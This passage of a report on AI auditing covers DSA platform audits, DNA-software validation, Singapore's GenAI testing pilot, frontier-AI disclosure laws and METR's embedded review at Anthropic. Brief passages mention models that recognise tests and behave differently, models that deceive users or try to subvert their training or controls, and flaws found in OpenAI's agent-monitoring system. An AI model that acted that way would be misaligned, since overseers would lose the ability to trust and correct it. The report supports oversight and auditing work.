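The other obstacle is computing time. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported a method that could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. The vendor's robustness test scores 2,000 CVs twice, so it would need 4,000 proofs. At 15 minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks on one machine. Newer methods may be faster, and small models need far less time.

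Proving only a random sample of scores takes less time. If the vendor used a different model for 5% of scores, checking 100 random scores would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of catching at least one. Those 100 proofs would take 25 hours. Protected hardware can also certify which program ran, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to on-demand audits, where an auditor asks for specific proofs, than to constant checking.

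For most CV tools, a confidentiality agreement and a test account will be enough. A proof is worthwhile when the vendor can't let any auditor see the model or data, or when many customers want to verify the same result themselves.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced a large public collection of compulsory audits. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance with the law, and must publish the report.

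Of the 19 services audited in 2024, all except Wikipedia received negative opinions, according to Compact (2026), a Dutch magazine on IT and auditing. In 2025, 19 of 23 did. A single failed duty is enough for a negative overall opinion, so these totals are little evidence of how thorough the auditors were.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first reports and found that they revealed few substantive breaches. He gives several reasons:

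- **Gaps:** EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, arguing that open investigations by the European Commission might produce contrary evidence. KPMG skipped six for TikTok. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the law, and these are the duties where an audit would matter most.
- **Missing criteria:** EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. EY copied the law's wording as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where they existed.
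- **Little testing:** auditors inspected whether features existed but apparently ran no broad tests. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's option for a feed without profiling didn't stay switched on, and EY didn't mention the problem.
- **Procedure over substance:** for YouTube, EY examined how the company had scored its risks, apparently without judging whether the scores were right.
- **Algorithms:** EY said it expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems".

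In his view, FTI Consulting did better when it audited X. It ran readability tests on the terms of service and criticised X's risk assessments even though the Commission was already investigating them. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X hired BDO instead for the next round. The change alone doesn't prove that X dropped FTI for its findings, but other auditors can see that criticising a client may lose them the work.

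*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four first-round audit reports on three duties. The law bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY passed both YouTube and Facebook. It wrote that it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults but gave no accuracy figure, and for Facebook it accepted users' stated ages as reasonable certainty.

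KPMG, by contrast, admitted it couldn't tell whether TikTok's feed controls had worked throughout the year, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admit limits give negative conclusions, while unsupported claims lead to positive ones. If that pattern continues, platforms will have good reason to prefer auditors who look less closely.

Four reports are a small sample, and Solarova and colleagues couldn't see the confidential annexes, which may contain the missing figures. They recommend running simulated user accounts and recording what the platform shows those accounts, and this is their own field of research.

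Others view the first assessments and audits more favorably. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* called them the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the platforms so far. Holznagel also values the internal rules they revealed, such as Facebook's interpretation of "without undue delay" as 72 hours when it handles complaints. But *Beyond Self-Reporting*, a legal study of the 19 first-round reports, found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

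### DNA software that met its standard

Detailed standards may not be enough to solve the problem of missing criteria. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) shows how an audit can satisfy a standard and still miss its purpose.

The study examined software that US crime laboratories use on DNA samples, which often contain DNA from several people. An analyst enters the sample, a suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software calculates how much more likely the evidence is if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did instead. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, say it has been used in more than 690,000 cases.

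Each laboratory has to test the software before using it on cases, and a US standard called ASB 018 describes how. Jin and colleagues found five public test reports, all on STRmix. On the most permissive reading, all five complied with the standard, but they fell short of its goals in several ways:

- The standard's goal is to test the analyst and the software together. Two laboratories instead gave the software the true number of contributors, which analysts don't know in real cases. In New York City's tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples.
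- New York City's report said that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain wrong results. The laboratory hadn't tested whether analysts do.
- Relatives' DNA is harder to tell apart, but three of the reports describe no mixtures made specifically to test for this.
- None of the laboratories used the failures it observed to set limits on when analysts may use the software.

Jin and colleagues blame the standard's wording, which often requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" something. They can do that in one sentence. A hiring standard that required vendors to consider CVs in a second language would have the same weakness. If it required vendors to test their systems on 300 such CVs and publish the error rate, it would be much harder to satisfy with a written statement alone.

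The permissive reading shows what the standard allows, and a real accreditor might be stricter. Only one of the five reports claims compliance, and three are older than the standard. The researchers estimate that about a hundred such reports exist, so the five may not be typical. But courts consider these standards. In one federal case, a judge counted compliance in favour of admitting the software's results.

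### What testers learned in Singapore

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched a pilot to learn how outsiders can test generative AI in real use. The pilot matched 17 organisations using generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve were for internal users, and most had a human in the loop.

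The rules excluded two common shortcuts. Testers had to examine the whole application and not just the underlying model, and AI Verify Foundation ruled out checks of process compliance. Participants drew these main lessons:

- Deciding what to test was hard, because the important risks depend on the use.
- Nobody had suitable test data ready. Testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications for the public, and usually had to create realistic and difficult cases themselves.
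- Final outputs weren't always enough. Checking the steps in between helped testers locate faults.
- Human review was too slow for large tests, so testers also used language models as judges. These needed careful design and comparison with human ratings.

Adding more AI judges helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for this. If n judges have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent judges:

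n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.5, nine judges provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that figure above two. A tester who uses the same family of models as the CV tool may therefore miss the same errors the tool does. Having a person check a random sample of the judges' verdicts would help reveal these shared errors.

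The pilot had about one testing firm per application, so it couldn't show whether two firms would reach the same verdict. Participants asked for common standards and an accreditation scheme for testers. A starter kit of voluntary guidelines followed. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, it initially covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attack. A vendor of hiring tools would have to add its own tests for unequal treatment.

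### When the audited firm pays

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for a company that sells AI audits, accept that clients will often pay their auditors, but ask for strict safeguards in return. The table lists remedies that they and Solarova and colleagues discuss, with an objection to each.

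| Remedy | Reason for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ban auditors from selling the client other services | Removes consulting income that an auditor might protect | The audit fee is still an incentive, and fewer experts can bid |
| Change auditors regularly | Prevents long, comfortable relationships | New auditors must learn the system, and a client can use the change to drop a critic |
| Make auditors liable for false assurance | Makes careless approval expensive | Auditors may add disclaimers or refuse difficult work |
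| Accredit auditors and standardise criteria | Sets a minimum level of skill and makes results comparable | Vague criteria still let weak audits pass, and somebody has to check the accreditors |
| Publish results | Lets outsiders spot weak work | Reports can expose trade secrets, and firms may choose lenient auditors to avoid embarrassment |
| Let a public body choose or fund the auditor | Stops the client from rewarding a friendly verdict | It needs money and expertise, and politicians may interfere |

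The DSA lets a platform keep the same auditor for up to ten consecutive years, which is a weak form of rotation. Having a public body choose the auditor would address the incentive most directly, and a levy on vendors could fund this. The AI Act creates no such arrangement for hiring tools.

Lam and colleagues prefer that auditors verify the client's own tests, partly because auditors may be poor judges of tests they ran themselves. They acknowledge that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. Given what happened in the DSA audits, an employer should insist on at least some direct tests, such as rerunning 50 scores that the auditor picks.

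Until the rules change, the employer can get some of the benefit by contract. It can choose the auditor even if the vendor pays, fix the fee before the work starts and have the report sent to both parties at the same time. The contract can also require the vendor to explain any change of auditor.

### Questions to ask about any audit report

1. Who chose the auditor, who paid, and what else does the auditor sell to them?
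2. Has the firm changed auditors, and what did the previous one conclude?
3. Which product, version, settings and dates does the conclusion cover?
4. Who wrote the criteria and thresholds, and did they do so before seeing the results?
5. What did the auditor leave out, and why?
6. Which tests did the auditor run, and which results came from the firm?
7. How closely did the test cases and the people involved resemble real use?
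8. What figures support words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate"?
9. Did missing evidence count for the firm or against it?
10. What failed, and what did the firm change as a result?
11. What result would have led the auditor to fail the system?

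## What frontier developers disclose and who checks it

The CV tool has one job, so its vendor can write a claim for each requirement and test it. The company that supplies the language model inside the tool can't do the same, because other customers use that model to write software, answer medical questions and run autonomous agents. Nobody can list every use in advance, let alone set an acceptable error rate for each.

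Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, therefore offer a different kind of evidence. They test what a model can do, especially where misuse could kill many people, as with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also describe their safeguards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

This evidence is harder to check than a selection rate. A model may fail to plan a cyberattack in a test only because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them.

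The developer holds almost everything an outsider would need to settle such doubts, including the training data, the earlier versions and the records of how its own staff use the model. Some of the most severe risks may arise from that internal use, often long before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). An outsider who tests only the finished product arrives too late to catch them. (Apollo evaluates models for a living, so it benefits if developers accept this argument.)

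### What the law requires

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Every provider must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

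Under the duty to inform, the model's supplier has to tell the CV tool's vendor what the model can and can't do. It doesn't have to explain how the model treats warehouse workers' CVs, so the vendor still has to test that itself.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble it, starts on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
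|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Largely the same as California |
| What the public gets | Summary of training content | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Largely the same as California |
| What only authorities get | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents | Summaries of risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
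| Usual deadline for incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. California's $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, so the publicity around a violation would probably cost the company more than the fine.

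SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, which roughly means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model that led thousands of employers to reject qualified applicants would fall outside that definition. Its computing-power thresholds leave another gap, because a developer that trains more efficiently can build a dangerous model without reaching them.

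Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of information they removed, justify the removal as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require an outside audit, although the largest developers must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators.

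Both state laws could face a federal challenge. In January 2026 the Department of Justice set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only briefly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. When the code opened for signature, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

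The code's transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, which marks the items meant for the AI Office and those meant for companies that build on the model. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to write a safety framework that sets out in advance which risks they would accept, and to send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signatories publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

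Commitment 8 addresses unclear responsibility for risk, a problem that also affects small vendors. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) names four responsibilities that a provider must define and allocate. The holders in the table are typical examples.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A risk committee of the board |
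| Ownership | Managing the risk day to day | Head of research or of a product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on them | Chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process works | Head of internal audit |

The provider must describe this allocation in its safety framework and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Commission's study includes a detailed checklist for allocating the four roles, because it found the greatest need for clarification there. An auditor can check names and budgets fairly easily. To check the culture, the auditor might look for a release that someone delayed and ask what happened to that person.

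### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

Frontier developers began publishing safety documents before any law required it, and most now publish at least two kinds. One is the safety framework, which contains promises that depend on what future models can do. For example, a developer might promise to add specified safeguards before releasing any model that can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

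A system card accompanies a particular release and reports how the model did in tests of dangerous capabilities, how often it deceived users or obeyed harmful requests, and what safeguards surround it. System cards can exceed a hundred pages, far more than an ordinary model card, but a long card can still lack useful details. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records a complaint by Udbhav Tiwari, an executive at the messaging service Signal, that the cards for newer models had become less informative.

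Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that the total risk from its models is at a stated level. They come closest to the checkable claims in the CV vendor's file, but their arguments often depend on judgement. The February 2026 report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model.

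METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument with access to some non-public material. It found that the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers to reveal much about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence from after the release, including its own tests of the model.

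A developer can therefore publish a correct conclusion with a poor argument for it. Readers who check only whether the predicted catastrophe happened would not notice the poor argument, and the same method might fail with a more capable model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of what developers disclose is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. It gives each company one point for each item of information the company discloses, up to 100. The items cover how the company built the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

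The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025 and apparently the latest edition, reports an average of 40 for 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Without IBM, the average would be around 35.

According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven of the 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The scores are for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Both companies have since replaced those models.

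The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies cut back, because the researchers changed the items for the first time in 2025 and the set of companies also changed. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports large drops at individual companies. Meta, for example, fell from 60 to 31. The article attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

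Customers may influence how much developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four companies selling mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on how they built their models. Business customers sign contracts and answer to regulators, so they may ask more questions. Five of the largest developers finished in the middle, and the index's researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

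A high score doesn't show that a model is safe. A company could earn points for disclosing that it ran no test for biological risk, while a more careful competitor that kept its results private would earn none. The index is most useful to a buyer as a list of questions. The CV vendor could look up which items its supplier left blank and ask for that information before signing.

### Four levels of assurance

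*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more can't solve the problem alone, because many details are legitimately confidential and experts have to interpret them. It proposes that independent auditors see the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

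The auditors would examine the whole company instead of one model, because a model might pass every test while weak security lets someone steal it or staff give an unreleased version access to systems that nobody monitors.

Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- **Level 1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the minimum for frontier AI.
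- **Level 2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risk across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Level 3** leaves the auditor with still fewer assumptions. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

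Stating the level would help readers, because "independently audited" can currently mean two weeks with a test account or three months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one changes. The CV vendor's rule of marking a conclusion out of date after a new release works the same way, but a frontier developer may change its models and software so often that parts of an audit lapse within days.

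They also recommend accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accountants. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, so the proposal would bring their employers work. The levels rank audits by how much an auditor can know, but only experience with both can show whether a Level 2 audit catches more faults than a Level 1 audit.

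### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A recent METR assessment gives some idea of what deeper access achieves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

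METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

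One piece of evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

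Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see that the public figures allow a wide range of answers, but they have to trust METR on why the best answer is about two.

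METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

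The clearest benefit of access was that METR could compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

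METR therefore judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. "Not yet by a factor of two" is literally true of an acceleration of 1.97, so a reviewer who checked only that sentence would have passed it. METR could object because it had seen the uncertainty that the sentence left out.

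### The White House Accord

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published the deadlines that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

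| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Bring in an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce which technical safety controls it will build, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and review compliance |

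The list does not set a completion date, a scope or shared criteria for the audits, and it does not require anyone to publish a report, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to review only its password rules.

The order of the deadlines is awkward too, because each company hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The standards are internal, so six auditors may check against six different sets of standards. Audits of platforms under the Digital Services Act had the same weakness when auditors adopted the platforms' own definitions. And since each company hires its own auditor, none of these audits can reach the top of Ghanem and Al-Bander's independence scale.

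Government reviewers have also been secretive. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let a Commerce Department centre examine new models before release, mainly for national security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House completed a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models in August but had no plans to publish it. Smaller AI companies objected, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Without seeing the criteria, companies can't prepare to meet them and the public can't tell what standards an approved model has met.

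### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun giving outsiders access before the December deadlines. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access", and linked this access to its promises under the accord. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares.

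OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms that two of them published are fairly specific:

- **Apollo:** six people for four months. They will look at whether models try to subvert their own training or controls, during training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The access has set limits, but Apollo may publicly explain them.
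- **Transluce:** six weeks on site. Staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's, and that many safety researchers said this programme fell far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not Altman's pledge. He still welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily and the evaluators are credible.

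Outside testers can find real faults even with limited access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, though METR hasn't verified this. A reader could hardly have discovered such weaknesses from OpenAI's published documents.

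### How much should stay secret

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is easy to accept for details such as a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards. Publishing such details before the developer fixes the weakness would endanger people without helping most readers judge the risk.

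The claim that a disclosure would help competitors move faster is harder to assess. Keeping research methods secret may reduce risk if fast progress is dangerous, but it also protects the company's lead, and an outsider looking at a blacked-out paragraph can't tell which reason applied.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, not just the evaluators' verdicts. She took part in METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity. She argues that a verdict of "low risk" depends heavily on who reached it, because developers rarely make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring it.

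She expects three benefits from publication. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which they can rarely share privately for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists with no stake in faster AI development could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator. She accepts some limits on what is published, such as those in METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

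METR's reviews of Anthropic support both sides to some extent. Confidential access was enough for METR to find the miscounted survey response and the overconfident wording about a factor of two. But the public had only Anthropic's wording for about three months, and still can't examine the main evidence behind METR's correction. If METR had made a mistake, nobody outside the two organisations could easily have found it.

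Developers could publish much of the useful information by default, because it would rarely help an attacker or a competitor. This includes sample sizes, margins of error, failed tests, the evaluator's disagreements with the developer and a description of each redaction. Developers could give the rest to a regulator and to a second evaluator, who could check the first evaluator's reasoning.

Someone also has to settle disputes over what counts as sensitive. When a credit agency claims that information is a trade secret, EU law leaves the decision to an authority or court. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company had the final say over what METR could publish.
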